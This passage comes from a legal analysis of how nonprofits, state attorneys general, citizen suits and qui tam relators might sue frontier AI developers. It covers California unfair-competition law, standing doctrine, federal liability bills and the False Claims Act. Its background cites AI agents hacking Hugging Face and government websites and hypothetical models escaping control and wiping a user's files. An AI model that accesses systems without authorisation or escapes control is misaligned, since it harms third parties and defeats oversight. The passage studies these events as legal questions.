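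24 Chasa adds that the plaintiffs invoke SB 53 itself. The law is weak support for a freeze because it requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, which presupposes that they will keep developing models. But the companies cannot treat it as permission either. Under *Cel-Tech*, a statute shields a practice only if it clearly permits the practice or bars the suit, and leaving a practice unregulated does neither.

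Under the UCL, a private plaintiff who wins can get a court order and restitution of money that the defendant took from it, but not damages or penalties. The nonprofits would therefore gain no money beyond their legal fees, which a separate California statute can require the losing side to pay when a case benefits the public. Government lawyers can also seek civil penalties, as they do in a May 2026 case over scam advertisements described in BLB&G's *People of the State of California v. Meta*.

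### Whether SB 53 blocks a private suit for an order

SB 53 lets only the attorney general recover its civil penalties. A developer could argue that this also stops a nonprofit from relying on the law to get a court order. The legislature capped the penalty at $1 million, but an order that delays a major release could cost a developer far more. The legislature also considered private suits and allowed them only for safety employees who suffer retaliation. If anyone with a small financial loss could enforce the rest of the law, the choice of a single public enforcer would have little effect.

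Developers have some supporting precedent. In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court accepted that plaintiffs can sue over conduct that violates the state's statute on unfair insurance practices, which an Insurance Commissioner enforces, only if the conduct also breaks another law. A developer would argue that SB 53 should be treated the same way, since a missing assessment usually breaks no other law.

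The argument for allowing the suit starts with the wording of SB 53, whose restriction covers civil penalties, which a private UCL plaintiff cannot get anyway. The UCL provides that its remedies add to those in other laws unless a law expressly says otherwise. California's consumer privacy act does so by providing that nobody may use it as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53's penalty clause contains no such sentence. *Zhang* is also a special case, because the court had decided years earlier to end private suits under the insurance statute and did not want plaintiffs to revive them under the UCL.

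The argument for allowing the suit is stronger. *Cel-Tech* requires an actual bar, and a clause about who collects a penalty is hard to read as a bar on a different remedy. A court worried about disrupting the attorney general's work could still use its discretion to refuse an order in a particular case. The legislature could settle the matter by copying the sentence from the privacy act.

### Lost money and diverted staff time

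Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses, including car repair shops, over trivial violations and collecting settlements. Voters responded with Proposition 64. Under section 17204, a private plaintiff must now have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property as a result of" the practice. The loss can be small, but it has to be economic, so fear of a catastrophe is not enough.

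Advocacy groups rarely lose money directly, so they point to the time their staff had to spend on the problem. The California Supreme Court accepted this argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of discouraging its doctors from referring patients outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and contacting officials. The court held that staff time has economic value and that losing it can count as losing money or property.

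Under the ruling, an organisation has standing only if it had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice threatens that mission, and the organisation spent its resources responding to the threat. Time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it does not count, because otherwise any group could create its own standing by hiring a lawyer. Federal courts are stricter about when spending in response to a threat gives an organisation standing.

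LASST followed this model closely. In its complaint, it says that staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public, and that it gave three briefings on the attack. The four nonprofits likewise say they diverted resources from planned work to deal with the threatened harms from each company's models, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. EconoTimes mentions only Irreplaceable as having diverted resources. One plaintiff with standing would be enough for the case to proceed.

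The four groups face different problems in proving such a loss. The Alliance for Secure AI works on the risks described in the complaint, so it can easily show a threat to its mission. But the companies will ask what it would have been doing otherwise, since responding to dangerous AI is its normal work. Heat Initiative can more easily say that frontier AI took staff away from other work, but its mission is protecting children online, and it would have to explain how recursive self-improvement threatens that. Its chief executive answers in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) that the group wants to protect children's "entire future". A court may find that too broad, because almost any charity could say the same about any global danger.

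The loss must also result from the practice the plaintiff wants to stop. If Public Citizen spent a week explaining the Hugging Face attack, that week gives it a claim against OpenAI over hacking, but no obvious claim against Meta, or against Google for using AI in research. The plaintiffs need records that connect staff hours to each company, and preferably to each of the five practices. A judge will normally assume their factual claims are true at an early stage, so this problem is more likely to hurt them later, when they must produce evidence.

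A watchdog that discovered a missing assessment would have less to prove. It could show that the developer's omission led its staff to investigate, warn the public and brief officials, and it would be seeking an order about that same omission.

### How the companies are likely to respond

The companies can ask the judge to leave the matter to politicians. California courts sometimes refuse UCL orders that would draw them into complex policy or require constant supervision. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court refused to enforce minimum nursing hours because a judge would have had to monitor staffing at many care homes, a task better suited to the state health department. OpenAI made a related argument when the Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company had adequate safeguards. It said that regulating AI was a "political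 question" for Congress and the president.

This is probably the most serious threat to the suit. To freeze development, a judge would have to weigh the dangers of new models against their benefits and then test each model against the ceiling. The plaintiffs can reply that no agency is doing this work, and that courts may not decline a case just because the subject is difficult. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), an appeal court allowed a UCL claim over autism treatment to proceed because the judge would mainly be interpreting a contract and a statute. That reasoning would protect a suit over a missing assessment, in which the judge compares a published promise with what the developer did, but it would be less help to a plaintiff who wants a freeze.

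Public nuisance raises a different problem. California defines nuisance broadly to include anything that is injurious to health or interferes with the use of property, and a nuisance is public when it affects a considerable number of people. The state can sue without having been injured, but a private person can sue only if the nuisance is "specially injurious" to that person, meaning that the harm differs in kind from everyone else's. Human extinction, the gravest harm in the complaint, would affect everyone in the same way.

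The plaintiffs answer that they are suing under the UCL and borrowing the prohibition on public nuisances, so they need only the loss of money that section 17204 requires. *Stop Youth Addiction* supports them. But the nuisance statute lets a private person sue over a special injury "but not otherwise", which is much closer to an express bar than anything in SB 53's penalty clause. If the judge applies that limit, the plaintiffs would have to argue that their diverted staff time is itself a special injury.

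The executives' warnings matter because knowing about a danger can help make a company liable for a nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court upheld liability against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. That case differed from the nonprofits' suit because local governments brought it and the paint was already in homes.

The 2026 law on autonomous AI stops the companies from blaming their models, but they can still deny that further development will cause the harm the plaintiffs predict. Courts grant orders against likely harm, but many of the feared disasters, though they would be enormous, are improbable in any given year. The plaintiffs can more easily rely on the hacking incidents because these have happened repeatedly. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack without the filters that normally block dangerous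 hacking, so a judge could order better containment without stopping model development. LASST's request for an order against unauthorised access fits what has been proven more closely than a freeze does.

The companies may also invoke freedom of speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and an order that stops people from creating something expressive is especially hard to justify under the First Amendment. The plaintiffs can reply that they object to hacking and loss of control, regardless of what a model writes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even so, a general limit on capability is more vulnerable to this defence than a ban on hacking, because it would also stop models that improve only at writing or explaining things.

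In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed authors' UCL claims against OpenAI because they duplicated federal copyright law, according to Akin Gump's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024). The dismissal rested on federal pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. No comparable federal statute governs frontier development. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on superintelligence in September 2026, but EconoTimes notes that it has no mandatory timeline or sanction, and a voluntary pledge does not displace state law. The pre-emption defence would be much stronger if Congress passed a frontier AI law that excluded state rules.

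### The suits by Florida and eight other states

Public plaintiffs have asked courts for similar orders and do not have to show lost money. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General relies on the state's power to enforce its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices "in the public interest". On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

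After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would resume only with more safeguards. It is unclear how much the filing contributed to the pause, which California Political Review links to the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had reached US government websites.

Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. The states accuse the company of promoting ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. They seek penalties and want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

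| Plaintiff | Defendants | Must the plaintiff have lost money? | Limit sought on AI development or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | Five AI companies | Yes | No models above the companies' November 2026 level; no autonomous AI research into more capable ones |
| LASST | OpenAI | Yes | No unauthorised access to other people's computers |
| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No | No new models without outside oversight |
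| Eight states | OpenAI | No | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure alignment |

The states are stronger plaintiffs than the nonprofits, but the orders they request fit their complaints less well. Most of their allegations concern how ChatGPT interacts with its users, and OpenAI can argue that a court should correct the product and its marketing instead of controlling research on future models. The nonprofits, by contrast, are complaining about the activity they want to stop. The states' requests have one practical advantage because they are conditional. A judge can more easily order a company to accept an outside reviewer than decide how capable AI should be allowed to become, although a requirement to "ensure" alignment could amount to a ban if no developer knows how to meet it.

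California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did, also under public nuisance law and the UCL. He does not have to show a special injury or diverted staff time, so OpenAI could ask the court to pause the nonprofits' claims against it while his case proceeds. The nonprofits' claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division would remain, because his suit does not target those companies.

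## Federal bills that would let people sue, and the injury that federal courts require

The state frontier AI laws don't let nonprofits sue. Congress could, but none of the main federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 is known to do so. Some would let people sue after AI has harmed them, and the others rely on public officials for enforcement. Even if Congress allowed anyone to sue, a plaintiff in federal court would still have to show an injury in fact.

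### Who could sue under the bills

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products. A developer would be liable if it harmed a claimant by taking too little care over design or warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Harm includes physical injury, damaged property, emotional distress, and financial or reputational loss. Individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general could sue in federal court for damages, court orders and legal fees. A developer's failure to carry out an assessment would not be enough on its own to allow a suit.

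A developer's failure to do a required assessment could still help an injured person win. Under the bill, a product that does not comply with an applicable safety statute counts as defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses. Suppose a model that was never assessed for loss of control escapes and wipes a user's files. The user would argue that the breach of SB 53 made the model defective. The developer would answer that SB 53 regulates how companies behave and does not set a safety standard for products.

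It is unclear whether companies that suffer harm could sue under the bill. It has a section on harm "to business or consumer" and defines a claimant to include corporations, but its list of who may sue names only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. Hugging Face might therefore have no claim over an attack like the one in July 2026.

Two later proposals deal more directly with such attacks. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. It would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes it as a bill on damages for people harmed by AI. The same month, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability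 Act. It would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and they failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill builds on the federal anti-hacking statute, which already lets some victims sue over their losses.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, has liability rules much like those of the AI LEAD Act. Developers would face claims for negligence, defective products and broken warranties, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (Stone, 2026). Other bills would let people sue over matters outside frontier safety. The People-First Chatbot Act would cover harm from chatbots, according to the consumer group CFA (2026), and a bill listed in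 Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* would cover algorithmic discrimination.

The federal bill closest to the state frontier AI laws would not let private parties enforce it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year. The US attorney general could seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. State attorneys general who opt in could do the same, but their cases would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that published its framework 100 days late could face a penalty of up to $100 million.

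The FRONTIER Act does not mention private suits against developers. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal courts have refused to read a private right of action into a statute unless Congress showed it intended one. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Trahan among the sponsors. Together, her two proposals would have officials enforce the safety rules and let injured people sue for damages, which is the division of labour that Goldberg and Hansen defend.

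Two more bills rely on government action. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could impose penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating its emergency powers, and refer cases to the US attorney general. The bill would also exempt what companies tell the department from federal and state open-records laws, which would leave outsiders with less evidence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Its announced penalties are a "corporate death penalty" and up to 20 years in prison, according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death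 Penalty’*, and only a government could seek them.

| Proposal | Status | Who could act against a developer | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee | Individuals, classes of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Overrides only conflicting state law; states may go further |
| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | People harmed by AI | Unclear |
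| Trump America AI Act | Senate discussion draft, March 2026 | People harmed by AI; federal agencies | Overrides some state law; generally applicable law survives |
| FRONTIER Act | Referred to House committees, July 2026 | The US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Homeland Security; the US attorney general | No general override |
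| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced September 2026 | The government, under the announced penalties | Unclear |

The FRONTIER Act is the main threat to suits based on state law. It would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office expects it to replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A state could argue that the word "new" exempts its existing law, but under that reading the clause would pre-empt little.

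The FRONTIER Act would leave in place general laws that do not target AI developers, including negligence, public nuisance, and California's Unfair Competition Law. However, a nonprofit could no longer base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of SB 53. It could try to base the claim on the FRONTIER Act's own duties, as the customers in *Rose v. Bank of America* did with a federal banking law, and argue that this adds a remedy but no new obligation. The developer would rely on *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), in which the Supreme Court barred state-law claims that a company had deceived the Food and Drug Administration, because Congress had left it to the federal government to police such deception. A nonprofit enforcing a published promise would have a better case than the *Buckman* plaintiffs, but Congress's detailed scheme of public enforcement would count against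 it.

Saxena reported in September that Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and saw a chance of a floor vote on a combined AI bill in December. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They will have to decide whether companies should be liable only after someone suffers harm.

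### The Clean Water Act as a model

Congress has long let private parties sue under environmental law to prevent harm. The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets citizens sue a polluter if the pollution affects or may affect their interests.

A citizen must first send a notice to the polluter, the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the state, saying which limit the polluter broke and when. The citizen must then wait 60 days. If the federal or state government has already gone to court over the violation and is "diligently prosecuting" the case, the citizen cannot bring a separate suit but can join a government case in federal court. Otherwise the citizen can sue, provided the violation is continuing or likely to recur. The Supreme Court added that condition in *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), which ruled out citizen suits over wholly past violations.

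The penalty, which goes to the Treasury, can now exceed $60,000 a day for each violation. Few environmental groups could afford to sue if winners did not recover their legal and expert fees.

In the running example, the nonprofit's notice would identify the promised loss-of-control assessment and the model released without it. The developer would have 60 days to carry out the assessment, and the attorney general would have 60 days to take over. If neither acted, the nonprofit could ask a court to order the assessment.

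Because duplicate suits are barred, a violator may try to block a citizen suit by arranging for a friendly government to sue first. In 1992, an environmental group gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, which ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina. Laidlaw asked the state to sue first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, and the company paid the filing fee. On the last day of the notice period, the two sides settled for $100,000 and a promise that Laidlaw would make "every effort" to comply. A federal judge found that the state had not prosecuted diligently and let the group's case go ahead. A frontier AI law with a similar bar would need judges willing to examine whether the government had prosecuted diligently before it settled.

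Environmental citizen suits have remained fairly rare. Available counts suggest dozens to a few hundred federal suits a year across all the environmental statutes, most often under the Clean Water Act. Far more suits are filed under the federal law on unwanted calls, which lets plaintiffs collect money for each message. The comparison is rough because far more businesses make calls than discharge waste into rivers, but it suggests that sending penalties to the Treasury instead of to plaintiffs reduces the number of suits.

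Citizen suits can win large settlements and change what companies do. In 2019, Diane Wilson, a retired shrimper, and a local group won $50 million from Formosa Plastics in a settlement over plastic pellets that its Texas plant had released into nearby waters. The company agreed to stop releasing them and to pay for local environmental projects. *Private Citizen Suits and Public Enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) examined whether private suits merely replace government enforcement, and found that Clean Water Act suits led regulators to inspect less but not to punish less.

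*The Private Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Greve, 1990) objects that settlements often pay for projects that environmental groups favour, which gives the groups a financial interest in suing over easily proven violations. The Formosa settlement shows how this can happen, since its $50 million went to local projects instead of the Treasury. A frontier AI law could require settlements to follow the same rule as court-imposed penalties. Otherwise, a developer might settle by funding AI safety research at organisations close to the plaintiff.

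The Clean Water Act often makes violations easy to prove, in a way that would be hard to reproduce for AI. A factory's permit sets numerical limits, and the factory must measure its discharges and file public reports, which are often almost all the evidence plaintiffs need. A safety framework contains few numbers, and the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the meaning of a sentence. The FRONTIER Act's published annual audits, like those that Illinois will require from 2028, would be closer to a factory's reports, so a citizen suit would be more useful in that bill than in a law without audits.

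### Whose injury counts

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury in fact, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling would remedy the injury.

*Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) established that Congress cannot waive these requirements. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, and a conservation group used it to challenge a federal rule that limited protection of animals abroad. Two of its members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of threatened species and said they intended to return, but had no definite plans. The Supreme Court held that they faced no imminent injury and that a shared interest in having the law obeyed was not enough, so a plaintiff whose only interest is in enforcing the law cannot sue in federal court.

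The Court was more generous to plaintiffs in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the case that followed Laidlaw's arranged prosecution. The incinerator had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge imposed a penalty of $405,800 but found no proof that the discharges had harmed the environment. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs needed to show harm to themselves rather than to the environment, and that residents who had stopped fishing and swimming in the river out of reasonable concern had shown such harm. It also held that a penalty paid to the Treasury could remedy their injury by deterring further violations.

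That reasoning fails once the violation has stopped. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a Chicago manufacturer had for years failed to file required reports on its hazardous chemicals. It filed them after an environmental group sent a notice, and the group sued anyway. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because a penalty paid to the Treasury would not remedy any harm the late reports had caused the group. An AI developer could likewise ignore a duty to publish until a notice arrived, publish within 60 days and escape a private suit for penalties. The notice would still have led the developer to publish, but the threat of a suit would do little to make developers publish on time.

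A nonprofit can sue over an injury to one of its members, as Friends of the Earth did, but a watchdog without members must show an injury of its own. *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) made that harder. Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion challenged federal decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The groups argued that they had standing because they had spent money on studies and public education in response. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, holding that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Staff time that may be enough under California's Unfair Competition Law would therefore often not be enough in federal court.

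### Missing information and mistakes that stay inside a company

A watchdog may find it easier to show injury if it complains that a developer has withheld information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat the lobbying group AIPAC as a political committee, which would have forced AIPAC to disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court held that the voters had a concrete injury because they were denied information that a statute required AIPAC to publish and that they would have used to judge candidates. The injury counted even though millions of other voters lacked the same information.

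Later cases made it harder to sue over a statutory violation alone. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a website whose profile wrongly described him as married, wealthy and highly educated. The Supreme Court held that breaking a statute does not automatically cause a concrete injury. An incorrect postcode, for example, might harm nobody. The Court sent the case back to an appeals court, which found that errors about work and family could do real harm.

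*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied the rule to a class of 8,185 people whom TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The company had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court allowed those people to recover damages because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false alerts in their files, but TransUnion had not sent the alerts to any business during the period at issue, and the Court did not allow damages for the risk that it might have. The Court left open suits for a court order to prevent future harm that is imminent and substantial.

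Most breaches of a frontier AI rule would resemble the alerts that stayed in TransUnion's files. A developer that runs a model internally without the safeguards it promised may expose people outside the company to a risk that never materialises. Even if Congress set damages of $1,000 for everyone exposed, a federal court would refuse to award them in such a case.

Judge Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, applied the same reasoning to AI training in *Raw Story Media v. OpenAI* (2024). Two news sites accused OpenAI of removing authors' names and other copyright information from thousands of their articles before using them to train its models. Federal law forbids such removal in some circumstances and sets damages of at least $2,500 per violation. McMahon dismissed the case for lack of standing. She held that removing the information inside a training dataset had not by itself injured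 the publishers, and that ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of their articles. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Another judge of the same court, Jed Rakoff, let the news site *The Intercept* pursue a similar claim against OpenAI. Standing can therefore depend heavily on whether a judge thinks the alleged harm resembles a traditional injury such as copyright infringement.

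### Risk of future harm

Some courts accept a risk as an injury if the plaintiff can quantify it. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule that allowed further use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The federal appeals court in Washington first dismissed the case because the risk to any one person seemed trivial, but reversed itself after considering the risk over a lifetime. An expert estimated that the rule raised each person's chance of non-fatal skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000, so two to four of the group's nearly half a million members could be expected to develop it because of the rule. The court found that this was enough for standing, although the group lost on other grounds.

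The same court was more sceptical a year later, in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007). The case concerned warning systems for underinflated tyres, which federal regulators allowed to take up to 20 minutes to alert the driver. Public Citizen argued that a stricter standard would prevent accidents. The court required the group to show both that the rule substantially increased its members' risk of harm and that their total risk, including that increase, was substantial. The court feared that a looser test would let anyone challenge almost any safety rule, because almost any rule could be stricter. It asked for better evidence and dismissed the group's challenge in 2008 because the new figures did not meet the test.

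This would be difficult for AI. Suppose a breach were certain to cause a disaster that killed 50 people, about the threshold for a catastrophic risk in frontier AI laws. If everyone in the United States were equally exposed, each of about 340 million residents would face a 1 in 6.8 million chance of dying. To reach 1 in 200,000, the breach would have to add 1,700 expected deaths. It could do so by raising the chance of a disaster that killed 1.7 million people by a tenth of a percentage point.

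Many people who worry about AI would consider an increase of that size plausible, but it would be hard to prove. The expert in *NRDC* could use established models of how chemicals affect the ozone layer and how ultraviolet light causes cancer. No comparable model links a missing assessment to a number of deaths, and estimates of catastrophic risk from AI rest largely on judgment. A court could accept a lower probability for death than for treatable cancer, but it would still want to know how much the breach had added to the risk.

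### Four plaintiffs and an unpublished framework

Suppose Congress requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and allows "any person" to sue over a violation. One developer publishes nothing, and four plaintiffs ask a federal court to order it to publish a framework: a company that the developer's AI agents have hacked, a paying user, a researcher who studies safety frameworks, and a citizen who fears a catastrophe.

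The hacked company has the clearest injury, because it lost data and paid to repair its systems. But it must connect that loss to the missing document, and publishing a framework would not necessarily have stopped the attack. A past attack is also not enough to get a court order about future conduct. Under *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the company would have to show a real threat that the agents will attack it again, and then explain how publication would reduce that threat. Its case would be stronger if the developer had published a framework and then ignored a promise in it to keep its agents off the internet.

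The user could argue that the subscription was worth less than its price because the developer had not shown that the model was safe. Courts have accepted such claims from customers who paid extra because of a false statement, but here the developer made no statement and the model worked. A business user has a better argument if it needs the framework to decide whether to trust the model with confidential records, though its complaint is then about missing information rather than overpayment.

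The researcher has the best case because the law requires publication, the developer has withheld the document, and a court can order its release. She should also show what she cannot do without the document, such as finish a comparison of developers' safeguards or advise a legislature, because *TransUnion* suggests that missing information must have practical consequences for the plaintiff.

She could still lose if the court decides that Congress did not require publication for her benefit. In 2017, the privacy group EPIC tried to make a presidential commission produce a privacy assessment before it collected voters' data. The federal appeals court in Washington held that EPIC lacked standing because Congress had required such assessments to protect people's privacy, and EPIC was not a person whose data was at risk. A developer would argue that safety frameworks similarly exist to make companies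 think about danger, and that informing researchers is incidental. Congress could weaken that argument by stating in the law that the public needs frameworks to judge the risks of AI. The developer could also end the case by publishing, as the manufacturer did in *Steel Co.*

The researcher's advantage does not extend to every frontier AI rule. If the developer published its framework but skipped an assessment it had promised to carry out and keep confidential, she would have no right to demand a document. She would be asking the court to make the developer obey the law, and the plaintiffs in *Lujan* could not sue for that.

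The citizen would probably lose. His fear is sincere and may be reasonable, but everyone else shares it, and he cannot show how much the missing framework adds to his own risk. Buying emergency supplies would not help him, because the Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a harm that is not certainly impending. The residents in *Laidlaw* had also changed their behaviour out of fear, but nobody disputed that the incinerator was discharging mercury into the river they used.

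A state court could hear the citizen's claim if state law allowed it. A federal court could instead hear a plaintiff who sued over an injury to the government, as relators do.

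## Suing in the government's name under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets a person who was not injured sue in federal court when someone has cheated the federal government out of money. Congress passed it during the Civil War, when contractors were selling the Union Army shoddy supplies or billing for supplies they never delivered. The act promised half of the recovery to any private person who won a case. Abuses led Congress to cut that reward in 1943, and the suits nearly disappeared, according to Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority*. They returned after Congress again guaranteed a share to the private plaintiffs, called relators, in 1986.

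An AI developer that sells to a federal agency is liable under the Act if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. The Act counts recklessness about the truth as knowledge.

### From a sealed complaint to a share of the money

Suppose the developer in the running example sells its model to a federal agency and certifies that it assessed the model for loss of control. An engineer knows that it did not. To become the relator, she files a complaint in the government's name and gives the Justice Department substantially all her important evidence. Under the U.S. Code, the case stays secret for at least 60 days so the government can investigate before the developer finds out. Once she files, only the government can bring another suit based on the same facts.

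Judges can extend the 60 days the government has to decide whether to join a case, and the decision can take years. A former pharmacist at Omnicare, which supplies drugs to care homes, accused the company in June 2015 of billing for drugs without valid prescriptions. The government joined the case in December 2019, according to Mondaq's *DOJ, Omnicare, And CVS Reach Settlement Over Decade-Long False Claims Act Dispute* (2026). AI developers would release several generations of models during a delay that long.

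If the government joins, it runs the case. The engineer remains a party, but the government can settle over her objection if a judge finds the settlement fair. If the government declines, she can run the case herself. Mondaq reports that the government joined about a quarter of cases between 2009 and mid-2020. About 90% of the cases it joined ended in a settlement, compared with about 10% of those it declined. Part of that gap must come from the government choosing the stronger cases.

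The government can also end the suit. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government can decline a case, join it later and then move to dismiss it. Judges must grant that motion in "all but the most exceptional cases".

Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran three sites in Pfizer's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine, and later sued both companies under the Act over what she considered unreliable data. The government first declined to join the case, but later stepped in to end it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden its agencies with demands for documents. The Fifth Circuit approved the dismissal on 13 November 2026 in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026). An administration that considered an AI developer vital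 to national policy could end a suit against it on similar grounds, and no court would have to decide whether the developer had lied.

A defendant that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In the Omnicare case, a jury found a loss of $135.6 million, which was tripled to $406.8 million. Penalties added another $542 million because the company had submitted so many claims. The parties later proposed to settle for at least $440 million. The U.S. Code's *False Claims Act* (2020) lets a court reduce the multiple, to no less than double, for a company that cooperates fully and discloses everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation. The disclosure must come before any case or known investigation has begun.

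The relator receives 15 to 25% of the recovery if the government joins and 25 to 30% if it does not. The health insurer Independence Blue Cross paid $22.5 million to settle a suit over incorrect diagnoses that had increased its payments from Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. The relator received $3,825,000, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Whistleblower Case Ends In $22.5 Million Independence Blue Cross Settlement*. That was 17% of the settlement. If the government had declined the case and the relator had won the same sum alone, the relator's share would have been $5,625,000 to $6,750,000. The defendant also pays a successful relator's legal fees.

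Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before. Settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion, also a record, and more than $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.7 billion of the total concerned health care. But the total includes money that the government may never collect, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen that is still on appeal, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

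The Act also protects contractors who blow the whistle, whereas SB 53 protects only employees. A worker punished for trying to stop a false claim can win reinstatement and double back pay. Ventavia dismissed Jackson on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration, but the courts also rejected her retaliation claim under the Act as inadequately alleged. The trial judge found too little to suggest that she had done anything the Act protects, or that Ventavia knew of it. An AI engineer who warns her manager that a model is unsafe, without mentioning the government contract, could have the same difficulty.

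### Why a relator with no injury has standing

The engineer has lost nothing, and her hope of a reward does not give her standing. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court compared such a hope to a bet on the outcome of someone else's case. Jonathan Stevens had accused his former employer, a state agency, of overstating the hours its staff had worked on projects funded by federal grants, so any loss was the federal government's.

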